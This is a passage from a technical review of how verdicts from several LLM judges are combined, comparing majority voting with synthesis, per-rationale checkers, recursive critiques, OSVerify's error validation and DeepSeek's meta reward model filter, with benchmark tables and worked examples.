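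The consolidation prompt treats agreement among judges more cautiously than RTLC's does. It labels each finding with the judge that made it and asks the model to include in its output how many judges support each claim. But it describes the findings as unverified leads and tells the model to reopen each cited step before adopting a claim, warning that "Head-count is not evidence; only the trace is." The model also has to merge duplicates, keeping the most specific description, and add any errors that all the judges missed. Showing only the arguments, without the judges' names or final verdicts, would make counting harder but would hide potentially useful information. It is an open question whether the warning stops a model from following the majority.

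In practice, the reader removed true findings along with false ones. For the five smaller open models, the union found 78.5% of the faulty steps with a precision of 74.2%, while synthesis found 71.3% with a precision of 82.9%, and the balanced F1 was the same. Synthesis can still be the better choice when false alarms are a bigger problem than missed errors. Its output is also easier to use than a set of overlapping claims, because it is a single list without duplicates and with a quotation for each error. The scores don't measure the quality of the error descriptions, because they are based only on the step numbers.

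Synthesis also depends heavily on which model reads the judges' findings. When Wang, Singh and colleagues swapped that model and kept the findings fixed, the synthesis scores of the two open-model juries varied by 6.1 and 6.4 points, compared with 2.6 and 3.7 for deliberation. With a weak reader, Qwen3.6-27B, synthesis could score about seven points below deliberation. In deliberation, the judges reread the solution and can correct one another, whereas in synthesis one model decides after a single reading.

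The voting rule also mattered for a legal judge. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) compares four ways of assigning a final colour label to each point in a legal answer, including a majority vote of three judges and a final pass by Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a fine-tuned judge's output. The best, with a score of 0.852, was a hybrid that kept a red label if any judge assigned one and otherwise took the majority label. The final pass is only a partial test of synthesis because it refined one judge's output and didn't read all three.

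### Reasons or only conclusions

A developer also has to decide how much of each sample to give the meta-judge. With only the verdicts, it has the tally and its own reading of the case, but none of the judge's reasoning. Silva and colleagues found that published designs tend to supply more: the rationales, the original question and answer, the scoring rubric, and in some cases the pair of judgments whose scores differ most. Longer inputs cost more and may include the judge's errors as well as its evidence.

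Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2026), in *SMART*, tested one version of this choice while checking scientific claims, such as "Genetic deletion of JAM-A decreases gut permeability". That claim is false because JAM-A is a protein that helps to seal the gut wall. Their system generates pairs of opposite premises about a claim, keeps those it judges true, and rates from 1 to 10 how strongly each one supports or opposes the claim, with an explanation. Four kinds of judge then read either all the premises, the premises and the explanations, only the supporting premises, or only the opposing premises.

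The fifth rule, which the paper calls majority voting, averages the ratings on each side and picks the side with the higher average, rather than counting repeated verdicts. One supporting premise rated 9 would therefore outweigh five opposing premises rated 8. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the seven models tested, from Qwen3 1.7B to GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 183 claims in materials science and 394 in biomedicine. The last row is for a single model call with step-by-step reasoning and no premises.

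| Rule | Materials science (%) | Biomedicine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average rating ("majority voting") | 52.6 | 66.7 |
| Judge reads all premises | 60.7 | 71.9 |
| Judge reads all premises and explanations | 60.2 | 71.7 |
| Judge reads only opposing premises | 57.9 | 69.2 |
| Judge reads only supporting premises | 60.1 | 69.2 |
| One call, no premises | 61.7 | 68.1 |

Reading the premises together beat the average-rating rule by 8 points in materials science and 5 in biomedicine. But that rule was a weak baseline. It scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing on the materials claims, where a single call with no premises did better than any of the judges. Vallurupalli and Ferraro argue that the single call's score is inflated, because models often reject a claim for lack of evidence and happen to be right. When they discounted such verdicts, SMART was ahead by an average of 10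 points in materials science and 5 in biomedicine, excluding one small model that produced many errors. The results support using SMART to get better reasons for a verdict more than they show that a model reading the premises together beats a vote.

The explanations made almost no difference. Vallurupalli and Ferraro had suspected they might do harm, because the model wrote each one from a single premise, without access to the others. A judge's rationale usually covers the whole case, so their result may not apply to ordinary judging, but it shows that extra text does not necessarily add evidence.

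*Reasoning Jury* reports an experiment in which the reasons did help, although the model reading them was solving problems instead of judging. Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from NVIDIA, attempted 30 competition problems 64 times each, and the jury flagged errors in 877 of the 1,920 solutions. The model then retried the flagged problems under two conditions. In the first, it saw its earlier solution and the numbers of the faulty steps. In the second, it also saw what was wrong with each step and how serious the error was. Adding these descriptions raised the share of wrong answers it corrected from 39% (146 of 372) to 49% (181 of 372), and lowered the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones from 5.3% (27 of 505) to 3.6% (18 of 505).

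A meta-judge makes a similar choice when it reads criticism of an answer and decides whether to change the verdict. The descriptions in this experiment identified a specific step and explained the error, which a reader can check, while SMART's explanations mostly argued for a rating. A critic can test a rationale such as "20% of $80 is $16, but the discount applies to the original price" more easily than one that praises an answer's clear layout.

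The meta-judge can also receive evidence from outside the samples. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes an entry in a biomedical question-answering competition whose developers replaced majority voting with a model that selects the best of several candidate answers or merges them. The candidates are answers rather than verdicts, but the model does the same job as a meta-judge, and it also sees the documents retrieved for the question. The developers wanted it to penalise unsupported claims that a vote would let through, and they found it especially effective on yes/no, factual and list questions, where the documents can settle the answer. RTLC's critic gets no outside evidence, so if all ten of its rationales repeat a false claim, it can check the claim only against the model's own knowledge.

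## Checking each rationale before it counts

A synthesis call has to weigh ten rationales and choose a verdict in one pass. A checker has the smaller task of assessing whether a single rationale is sound, given the case. A program then combines the verdicts using these assessments.

In the jacket case the checker would run ten times. A strict checker would fail all seven rationales for B, five for the discount mistake and two for giving no calculation. If the three rationales for A pass, A wins by three votes to none.

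The program needs a rule for handling a vote whose rationale fails the check. The simplest rule drops the vote, as filtering does. The program could instead flip it, so that an unsound rationale for B counts as a vote for A, but this assumes that bad reasons always lead to wrong verdicts. A rationale that prefers A because A is shorter is unsound, but its verdict can still be right. The checker could also issue its own verdict after reading the rationale, which makes it a second judge that has already read the first judge's opinion.

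### Why a check might be easier than a judgment

A judge has to search all of a long answer to find an error, but it only has to look in one place to test an error that somebody has already named. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 94 proofs of research-level maths problems, using GPT-OSS-120B for both tasks with 15 votes per decision. The model's AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged single alleged errors. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen bad item as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5.

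However, the two figures come from different items. Humans labelled the proofs, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the alleged errors as real or not. Some false alarms may be very easy to dismiss, which would raise the second score. That score also leaves out every wrong proof in which nobody alleged the real error. The comparison supports the idea that checking is easier, but the gap in a complete system could be smaller than 0.22.

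### Three judges, each with a checker

Kalra and Tang (2025) add a checker after each vote. Their paper, *VERDICT*, presents an open-source library from the company Haize Labs for building judges out of several model calls. They tested one such judge on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists in fields such as medicine and law, with answers from language models that experts checked for factual errors. The judge decides whether an answer contains a hallucination, meaning a claim that an expert would reject as false.

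In the example code for Haize Labs' *Verdict*, GPT-4o answers yes or no with an explanation, at temperature 0.7. A second GPT-4o call, at temperature 0, checks that explanation and decision and gives its own yes or no. The program runs this pair of calls three times and pools the three results, so each case takes six calls. The pipeline scored 79.17%, compared with 64.67% for a single GPT-4o call and 69.91% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

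Those 14.5 points combine the effects of several changes, because Kalra and Tang copied the single-call scores from a public leaderboard and did not run three plain votes themselves. Some of the gain could come from ordinary voting. If one call is right 64.67% of the time, a majority of three independent votes can be right at most 72.8% of the time, however the accuracy varies from case to case. (Voting reaches that maximum when each call has a 75% chance of being right on 86% of cases and no chance on the rest.) Voting alone therefore can't explain the last 6.4 points. The checker might explain them, but so might a better prompt than the leaderboard's, the written explanation, or the pooling rule. The leaderboard also lists an older version of GPT-4o at 59.6%, so changing the model version can move the baseline by five points. The same pipeline with GPT-4o mini scored 67.72%, but the table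 has no single-call score for GPT-4o mini to compare it with.

The pooling rule is unclear. The paper describes the final step, MaxPoolUnit, as taking the maximum of the three outputs, which for a yes/no label returns "yes" if any of them is "yes". But a comment in Haize Labs' code describes it as a vote for the most popular response, which would require at least two "yes" outputs. The comment is more specific and probably describes what ran.

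The choice of rule can change accuracy by several points without any extra calls. Suppose that each branch says "yes" to half of the hallucinated answers and 10% of the sound ones, and that the branches are independent. A majority of three catches 50% of the hallucinations and raises false alarms on 2.8% of the sound answers. The maximum, which flags an answer if any branch says "yes", catches 87.5% and raises false alarms on 27.1%. If half the answers contain hallucinations, accuracy is 70% for one branch, 73.6% for the majority and 80.2% for the maximum.

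For the result to be usable, the ExpertQA checker's "yes" must also refer to the answer itself, not to the judge's explanation. In another example from Haize Labs, a judge scores a conversation for politeness, and the checker answers "yes" if the judge's explanation refers correctly to the conversation. If the ExpertQA checker worked that way, a sound explanation for "no hallucination" would enter the pool as a "yes". When the label refers to the answer, the second call is a new judgment by a model that has read the first one.

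### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison that the Verdict experiment lacks, first with people and then with models. They hypothesise that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work, because the first critique has already picked out the steps that matter. They compare this to a manager assessing a subordinate's report instead of redoing the analysis.

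The protocol starts with two people, or two model samples, independently answering the same question and explaining their reasoning. In a critique, a critic reads both responses and gives their own answer with reasons. In a critique of critique, or second-order critique, a critic reads the question, the two responses and two critiques, and answers again. In a third-order critique, the critic also reads two second-order critiques. At every level the critic answers the original question and may reject everything they have read and propose something else, so the protocol mixes checking earlier answers with judging the question afresh.

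Two baselines test whether higher-order critiques are worth the extra effort. The *effort-matched vote* takes a majority vote using the same amount of work, counting each response or critique as one unit. A second-order critique takes five units, counting the two responses, the two critiques and the second-order critique itself. The same effort is enough for a majority vote over five responses, or over three critiques of two responses. A third-order critique takes seven units, enough for a vote over seven responses, five critiques of one pair, or three second-order critiques. The *naive vote* adds no work. It takes the most frequent answer among everything a critic would have read and breaks ties at random.

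The assumption that each unit takes the same effort holds up fairly well for people. In Wen and colleagues' timings, five responses to a high-school maths question took about 73 minutes in total, and the chain leading to one second-order critique took about 74. On Chinese reading questions, the chain was about 15 minutes shorter. For a model, the input grows at each level, so the same number of calls doesn't use the same number of tokens.

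### What people gained

The first experiment used 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. CET-6 is an English exam for Chinese university students, the two GAOKAO sets come from the national university entrance exam, and KAOGONG is the civil service exam. The figure-reasoning questions are visual puzzles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Effort is equal across the last three columns.

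| Task | One response | Vote of five responses | Vote of three critiques | One critique of critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET-6 | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| GAOKAO Math | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| GAOKAO Chinese | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| KAOGONG | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Second-order critiques were 12 to 24 points more accurate than single responses, but voting alone achieved most of that gain. Each task had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points. The second-order critique beat the vote of three critiques by two or three questions in maths, one or two in figure reasoning, and less than one in the other three tasks. The total lead is about five questions out of 320. The second-order critique never scored below the vote, which is mildly encouraging, but a repeat could easily give a different result.

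Adding a third level helped a little more. Wen and colleagues tried it on two tasks, scoring 67.2% on CET-6 and 93.8% on GAOKAO Math, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best effort-matched votes. These leads amount to between one and three questions.

The naive vote is a much weaker test. For a first-level critique, it takes two responses and picks one at random when they disagree, so it is no better on average than one response. For a second-order critique, it scored below the average single critique on all five tasks, so copying the answer from one of the two critiques at random would have done better.

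Annotators mostly became faster and more confident at the higher levels. On the Chinese questions, a response took 17.8 minutes and a second-order critique took 10.3. The work may have been easier, or annotators may have approved quickly when two critiques agreed. The annotation guidelines discouraged such quick approval, giving "Critics 1/2 are correct, the answer should be (B)" as an example of low-quality work.

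### People reading model critiques

The second experiment tests whether people can supervise a model that is better than they are at the task. Wen and colleagues chose the hardest multiple-choice questions from the GAOKAO maths paper and reading questions from TEM4, an exam for students majoring in English. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters produced responses, critiques and second-order critiques. The same annotators read the last pair of outputs at each level and answered. In the table, the figure in brackets is the model's own accuracy on the outputs the person read.

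| Task and model | Person alone | Reads responses | Reads critiques | Reads second-order critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAOKAO Math, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 (46.1) | 56.3 (47.7) | 54.7 (50.8) |
| GAOKAO Math, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 (63.3) | 70.3 (61.7) | 65.6 (64.1) |
| TEM4, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 (52.3) | 67.2 (61.7) | 64.1 (64.8) |
| TEM4, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 (65.6) | 64.1 (65.6) | 71.9 (68.0) |

People did worse than the model when they worked alone, but they beat the outputs they were reading in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 8.6 points. This suggests that a weaker reader can add something to a stronger model's reasoning. The benefit of higher levels is less clear, because accuracy was lower at the last level than at the one before it in three of the four rows.

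The table doesn't include a vote over the same number of model outputs, so it can't show that a person is a better second stage than a vote. Wen and colleagues also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. That left only questions where samples disagree, so a reader has more to choose between than in ordinary use.

### Models reading model critiques

The third experiment replaced the people with models, which is the relevant case for an automatic meta-judge. For each question, Wen and colleagues had the model write seven responses, five critiques, three second-order critiques and one third-order critique, and they repeated this ten times. The questions came from five datasets covering maths, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and reading. In most settings, critiques at any level did little to improve on the accuracy of the first responses.

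The results looked better on hard questions, which Wen and colleagues selected as those a model answered correctly more than 0% but less than 70% of the time. They reported two models in detail. With Qwen2.5 14B, the third-order critique beat a vote of five critiques on all five datasets, by 0.2 to 3.7 points. With Gemma 2 9B, it beat the vote on two datasets and lost on three. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, a single first-level critique was more accurate than the third-order critique for both models and used less than half as many calls.

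The critic's accuracy on the hard questions, broken down by whether the two texts it received were right, explains much of this.

| Model and level | Both inputs right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, critique | 64.3 | 42.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second-order | 89.8 | 46.5 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, third-order | 92.8 | 51.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, critique | 98.4 | 55.5 | 1.1 |
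| Qwen2.5 14B, second-order | 97.1 | 55.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, third-order | 98.9 | 52.3 | 1.3 |

When its two inputs agreed, Qwen almost always followed them, whether they were right or wrong. When one was right and the other wrong, it chose correctly 52 to 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Gemma's first critique was more independent. It was correct in 13.6% of the cases where both inputs were wrong, but incorrect in 35.7% of those where both were right. By the third level, Gemma followed its inputs nearly as often as Qwen did.

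Selecting hard questions makes Gemma's kind of independence look like skill. If 10 of 100 hard questions have two right responses, 30 have one and 60 have none, then 25% of responses are right, and a Gemma critique would be right 27.3% of the time at the rates in the table. If 50 questions had two right responses, 30 had one and 20 had none, 65% of responses would be right, but only 47.6% of critiques would be right at the same rates. The rates might well be better on easier questions, but the selected set leaves out most of the cases in which a critic can make the result worse.

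The prompts may also have encouraged compliance. The third-order prompt includes a worked example about which element has atomic number 6. Its model answer cites the agreement of both reviewers and both judges, and bases the final choice "on this consensus". The human guidelines class something close to this as poor work. A prompt that made the model test a named step could do better, although a model that shares the original mistake may still accept that step.

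### Checking alleged errors one by one

OSVerify (Nie et al., October 2026) is built around such a test. It screens maths proofs before human experts read them. Valid proofs are rare and valuable, so the system has to reject as many wrong ones as possible while rejecting at most a small fixed share of the valid ones, such as 5%.

A *proposer* first looks for errors. It reads the whole proof, then splits it into two parts and each part into two again, stopping early if a part is too small to divide. At every stage it sees the full proof but concentrates on one part, lists possible errors there and explains why each would invalidate the result. A *validator* then receives the problem, the proof and one alleged error, and classifies the error 16 times as not real, minor or substantial. A proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any of its alleged errors receives, and the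 program rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

The system votes on each claim and takes the maximum across claims. Taking the maximum makes sense because one real error invalidates a proof, but the validator has to filter out false alarms, or a single mistaken "yes" would reject a valid proof.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify against 16 votes on the whole proof, using the same model for all roles. The table gives the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. Putnam100 contains 108 proofs for problems from an American university competition, and FirstProof is the research-level set.

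| Model | Test set | Vote on whole proofs (%) | OSVerify (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Putnam100 | 38.4 | 70.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Hard2Verify | 69.2 | 84.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | FirstProof | 35.9 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | Putnam100 | 58.1 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | Hard2Verify | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | FirstProof | 42.6 | 60.0 |

OSVerify makes far more calls than the vote in this table. On Hard2Verify it used about 187,000 tokens per proof, roughly half of them for validation, so Nie and colleagues also compared the methods at matched token budgets, counting input and output. With GPT-OSS-120B and about 128,000 tokens per Putnam proof, voting rejected 41.4% of the wrong proofs and OSVerify rejected 86.2%. OSVerify was never behind at any budget they plotted. Going from 16 to 64 votes lowered voting's rejection rate from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof.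 These results are much stronger evidence for a second stage than the results for critiques of critiques.

The main weakness is that the test sets are small. Putnam100 has 50 valid proofs, Hard2Verify 37 and FirstProof 35, so a 5% limit allows two false rejections in the first and one in each of the others. A single proof can therefore shift the threshold and the score. Nie and colleagues also chose each method's threshold, and its best setting for each budget, on the test proofs themselves. OSVerify had two settings to tune, the depth of splitting and the number of validator votes, while the vote had one.

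To avoid the problem with the threshold, Nie and colleagues ran a further test in which they set it on 100 valid proofs of other Putnam problems and then applied it to Putnam100. With a 5% target, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong proofs and two of the 50 valid ones. The vote rejected nothing. At least two of the 100 valid proofs had received 16 rejections out of 16, so no threshold on the vote count could meet the target. With a 10% target, OSVerify rejected 47 wrong proofs and the vote rejected 17.

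The validator can also check errors that a different judge has found, and this use is the closest to a meta-judge over existing rationales. Nie and colleagues tried it on Hard2Verify with two other systems. In one, several model instances debate a proof, and the other checks a proof in self-contained blocks. Under the 5% limit, validating each reported error instead of voting over repeated runs raised the share of wrong proofs rejected from 78.8% to 84.6% for the debate system and from 89.6% to 94.4% for the block checker.

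Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. In every preprint, it found mistakes that human experts confirmed, though the main conclusions still held after correction. The team didn't run a vote on the same papers, so the result shows that the system is useful but not that it beats voting.

They then trained the GPT-OSS-120B validator on 1,687 alleged errors, rewarding it for correctly separating substantial errors from the rest. Under the 5% limit, the share of wrong proofs rejected rose from 70.4% to 89.6% on Putnam100 and from 58.0% to 62.3% on FirstProof, but fell from 84.7% to 83.2% on Hard2Verify. The untrained validator already confirmed an error in nearly every wrong proof where the proposer had found one, and no validator can confirm an error that the proposer missed.

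## Training a reward model to filter the vote

Nie and colleagues trained their validator on labelled errors in maths proofs. The Chinese company DeepSeek had similarly trained a meta reward model on labelled judgments on any subject, to filter its judge's votes. Scoring samples with a trained model goes back at least to 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues used it to choose among candidate solutions, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026).

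### How DeepSeek-GRM scores answers

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the base judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B. A generative reward model (GRM) writes its assessment as text, from which a program extracts the scores, while a scalar reward model outputs only a number.

Given a question and some candidate answers, DeepSeek-GRM first writes a few weighted criteria that suit the question, which the paper calls principles. For a coding question, it might give 40% of the weight to correct calculation and 10% to efficiency. It then writes a critique that compares the answers, and ends with a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each one.

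DeepSeek built the judge by fine-tuning Google's open model Gemma-2-27B on critiques that had led to the right scores, then training it with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 when the answer labeled best got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

With k samples, the final score of answer i is the sum

Sᵢ = Σ Sᵢⱼ, over j = 1 to k,

where Sᵢⱼ is its score in sample j. The program shuffles the answers before each sample, so the samples don't all share one order bias, as they can in RTLC.

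### What the filter learns from

The meta reward model is a scalar model, also based on Gemma-2-27B. It reads the conversation, the candidate answers and one sampled critique, and outputs one number. In training, the label z is 1 if the critique's scores put the known best answer strictly ahead of every other answer, and 0 if they don't. If q is the model's predicted probability that z is 1, the loss on that sample is the binary cross-entropy

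−[z · ln q + (1 − z) · ln(1 − q)].

A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the critique was right and 2.30 if it was wrong.

DeepSeek-V2.5, an older model, wrote some of the filter's training critiques when the company was collecting data to fine-tune the judge. The training set excludes critiques from that collection whose prompts revealed the best answer. DeepSeek-GRM-27B itself wrote the rest, three per case, and including them makes the training data resemble the critiques that the filter will score in use.

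The filter therefore adds information that a majority vote can't get from counting the judge's outputs, such as which kinds of critique usually end in a wrong verdict. The meta reward model can learn this from labelled cases, but it needs a lot of them. DeepSeek reused the judge's preference datasets, which supplied 186,000 critiques for fine-tuning and 237,000 examples for reinforcement learning.

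The label depends only on the scores, so a correct verdict with bad reasons counts as a success. When there are two answers, all samples with the same verdict on a case share a label. The meta reward model could therefore reduce its loss by working out which answer is better and favouring the critiques that agree, without checking their reasoning.

### Four samples of the jacket case

In this example with invented numbers, the judge scores the jacket answers four times, and the meta reward model gives each sample a probability of being right.

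| Rationale | Score for A ($100) | Score for B ($96) | Probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 20% of $80 and adds it back | 3 | 9 | 0.05 |
| Praises B's clear layout | 5 | 8 | 0.20 |
| Finds both plausible, slightly prefers B's working | 6 | 7 | 0.40 |
| Divides 80 by 0.8 | 9 | 3 | 0.90 |

The plain sum is 23 for A and 27 for B, so B wins. The filter keeps the last two samples, the half with the highest probabilities. Their sum is 15 for A and 10 for B, so A wins, even though three of the four samples scored B higher. One of the kept rationales is wrong, but it scores B only slightly higher than A, so it doesn't change the result. If it had scored A at 2 and B at 10, B would still have won after filtering, by 13 to 11.

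Liu and colleagues give a real example with three samples of a judge comparing two pieces of code. One sample gave both answers an 8 because it found the same kind of mistake in each, although only one had it. The other two favored the correct answer, 9 to 5 and 10 to 7. The meta reward model's outputs were −15.8 for the tie and 1.3 and 1.7 for the other two. If these are log-odds, as is usual with this loss, the probabilities are about one in seven million, 79% and 84%.

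This case is weaker evidence for the filter than it looks, because a tied sample adds the same amount to both sides and dropping it can't change the winner. The correct answer wins by 27 to 20 with the tie and 19 to 12 without it. Ties are also easy to reject, because every tie is labeled wrong in training and the two equal scores appear in the model's input text.

### Gains on four benchmarks

DeepSeek tested the filter on RewardBench and three other benchmarks. PPE Preference contains pairs of answers that crowd workers compared, and PPE Correctness contains answers to tasks with checkable results. RMB tests judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and some of its items have more than two answers. The last column is the average score across the four.

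| Method | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| One run at temperature 0 | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Sum of 8 samples | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| Best 4 of 8 | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| Sum of 32 samples | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Best 1 of 32 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |
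| Best 8 of 32 | 89.7 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| Best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Keeping the best half of the samples adds 1.4 points to the average at 8 samples and 1.8 at 32. The paper reports a total gain of 4.9 points for 32 filtered samples, relative to one sample at a temperature of 0.5. A single run at temperature 0 takes the same compute as that sample and scores two points higher. Relative to the temperature 0 run, summing 32 samples adds 1.1 points, and filtering adds another 1.8.

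The gains vary a lot by subject. The next table compares the filter with two scalar reward models that DeepSeek trained from the same Gemma model, using as much of the same data as their format allowed.

| Test | The two scalar models | Sum of 32 samples | Best 16 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, hard chat | 86.2 and 86.8 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 89.8 and 92.0 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
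| RewardBench, safety | 75.7 and 52.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| PPE, following instructions | 66.0 and 62.9 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| PPE, code | 68.8 and 63.1 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| RMB, harmlessness pairs | 51.0 and 55.5 | 77.0 | 77.4 |

The filter helped most on tests where the scalar models were better than the judge, and did little on safety and harmlessness, where they were much worse. This is expected if the meta reward model partly judges the answers itself. But if it did only that, the filter should have harmed the safety results more. It should also have gained more than the less than one point it did on code, where the judge performed at about chance, unless the judge's samples nearly always agreed there. The filter also beat both scalar models on instruction-following, so the critiques probably contribute something.

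Giving the meta reward model only the scores, without the critique, would help to settle this. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports a related test, in which a judge ranked candidate solutions less well when it saw only the answers or only the rationales, with an AUC of about 0.65 in both cases. Those rationales were arguments for solutions, not critiques, so the result supports the use of rationales but doesn't show that DeepSeek's filter uses the critiques.

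For tasks with checkable answers, other methods score higher with less compute. DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, one of the scalar models, scored 66.7 on PPE Correctness in a single pass, compared with 63.2 for 32 filtered samples. The judge scored 91.6 when its prompt included the correct answer.

### Picking one rationale or voting among several

The results for keeping one sample show that DeepSeek's filter does not recognise the best critique reliably enough to replace the vote. On PPE Correctness, the top-rated critique of 32 was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 59.5% for a random one, so the ratings are informative. On RMB, the top-rated critique scored 65.2, hardly better than a random one's 64.4 and 4.5 points below the plain sum.

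Picking only the highest-rated of 32 samples also makes the result vulnerable to the filter's mistakes, because the meta reward model has often overestimated that sample. Keeping 8 or 16 samples lets the others outvote a bad one, and in this test the average rose from 71.5 with one sample to 72.7 with 8 and 72.8 with 16. One sample was best on PPE Correctness and 16 on RMB, so a developer would have to choose the number using labelled cases outside the test.

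*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* reports similar results for solutions rather than verdicts. When more than 62.5% but not all of the candidate solutions were correct, the judge's top choice was 3.22 points less accurate than a majority vote. Rules that combined the vote count with the judge's ranking often selected correct answers that were outnumbered, and they beat the majority vote on the same candidates.

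### The cost, and cases unlike the training data

Each filtered sample requires one generated critique and one pass of the meta reward model, a second 27-billion-parameter model, over the case and that critique. The meta reward model writes no text, so its pass should take less compute than the judge's, which reads the case and writes the critique. Eight filtered samples should therefore take less compute than sixteen plain ones. They scored 72.0, a point more than 32 plain samples, so the filter beats plain voting here even on a high estimate of its compute. This comparison leaves out training. DeepSeek trained the judge for about 35 hours on 128 A100 GPUs, and the filter needed its own training run.

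Liu and colleagues also compare repeated sampling with using a bigger judge. On RewardBench, 32 plain votes from the 27B judge scored 88.5, about the same as a 671B DeepSeek-GRM (88.4), and eight filtered samples scored 89.8. But the larger model had far less training as a judge, with only 50,000 critiques and no reinforcement learning, so a fully trained one might well have scored higher.

The experiments don't show how well the filter works on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues retrained the judge without its maths data, and its RewardBench score fell from 86.0 to 83.0. Its score on hard chat questions fell by nearly eight points, so missing training data in one subject can lower scores in others. They didn't repeat this test with the filter or try the filter on critiques from another judge.

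*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) later tested a smaller version of the judge, DeepSeek-GRM-16B, without the filter. It scored 76.8 on RewardBench and 56.0 on the harder RewardBench 2, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, scored 95.5 and 92.1. A developer with a judge as strong as V3.2 would have to train a new filter on that judge's critiques, and would need many more cases to collect enough wrong critiques because the judge makes so few errors.

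### Filtering with a rubric and a threshold

A developer without labels can ask ordinary language models to score the rationales, as Li and colleagues did with seven criteria and a threshold of 4.5 out of 5. In their test, GPT-4o mini judged each of the 350 main JudgeBench pairs once, and 61.7% of its verdicts were right. Among the judgments that both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above the threshold, 77.3% were right.

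With only one verdict per pair, however, a filter can't correct errors. If the dropped pairs keep their original verdicts, overall accuracy is still 61.7%. The 77.3% is useful for deciding which verdicts to trust and which to send to a person or a stronger judge.

The paper doesn't report how many pairs the filter dropped, which matters for that use, but the percentages give a lower limit. On the knowledge questions, the filtered precision of 79.07% is possible only if the filter kept 43 or 86 of the 154 judgments. Across all four subjects, the same reasoning shows that the filter dropped at least 116 of the 350 pairs, or about a third. The overall precision is an average of the four subjects' precisions, weighted by the number of pairs each subject had before filtering, so it isn't the share of all kept judgments that were right.

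Much of the gain in precision came from the strict threshold. When a single model only marked each judgment correct or wrong, precision was between 61.6% and 63.4%, almost the same as with no filter. The scorer's ability also made a big difference. Llama 3.1 8B judged at chance level on JudgeBench, and scoring its own judgments raised precision only from 50.3% to 51.8%. When GPT-4o did the scoring, precision reached 67.8%.

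With ten samples per case, a threshold would give a filtered vote without any training, but Li and colleagues didn't try this. A threshold can leave a case with no samples. Keeping the best half always produces a verdict, but it lets bad rationales through when all of them are bad.

### Weighting the judges instead of the rationales

If the votes come from several models, a program can give the more reliable ones more weight. If a judge is right with probability p on yes/no questions and the judges' errors are independent, the best weight for its vote is ln(p/(1 − p)). A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% judge outweighs five 60% judges but not six.

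*SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) estimates these probabilities almost without labels, using 250 labeled cases only to choose settings. It trains a small language model, GPT-2, to read each case and predict every judge's verdict. The model must first estimate which of two answers is correct, then predict the verdicts from that estimate. The gap between the estimate and a judge's verdicts shows how reliable the judge is. The final decision combines the estimate with the weighted votes.

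With eight to ten small open judges, the method raised accuracy at spotting made-up facts in dialogue from 76.2% with majority voting to 81.1%. It gained much less on TruthfulQA (67.5% to 68.8%) and on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots (63.9% to 64.4%). More than half of the dialogue gain did not come from the weights, because GPT-2 reached 78.8% when Sun and colleagues trained it only to copy the majority vote. This suggests that GPT-2 could already do some of the task. When trained on only 1,000 cases, the method did not reliably beat the vote. On the Chatbot Arena data, showing each pair in both orders and averaging raised the plain vote's accuracy by 2.4 points, much more than the weights did, but doubled the number of calls.

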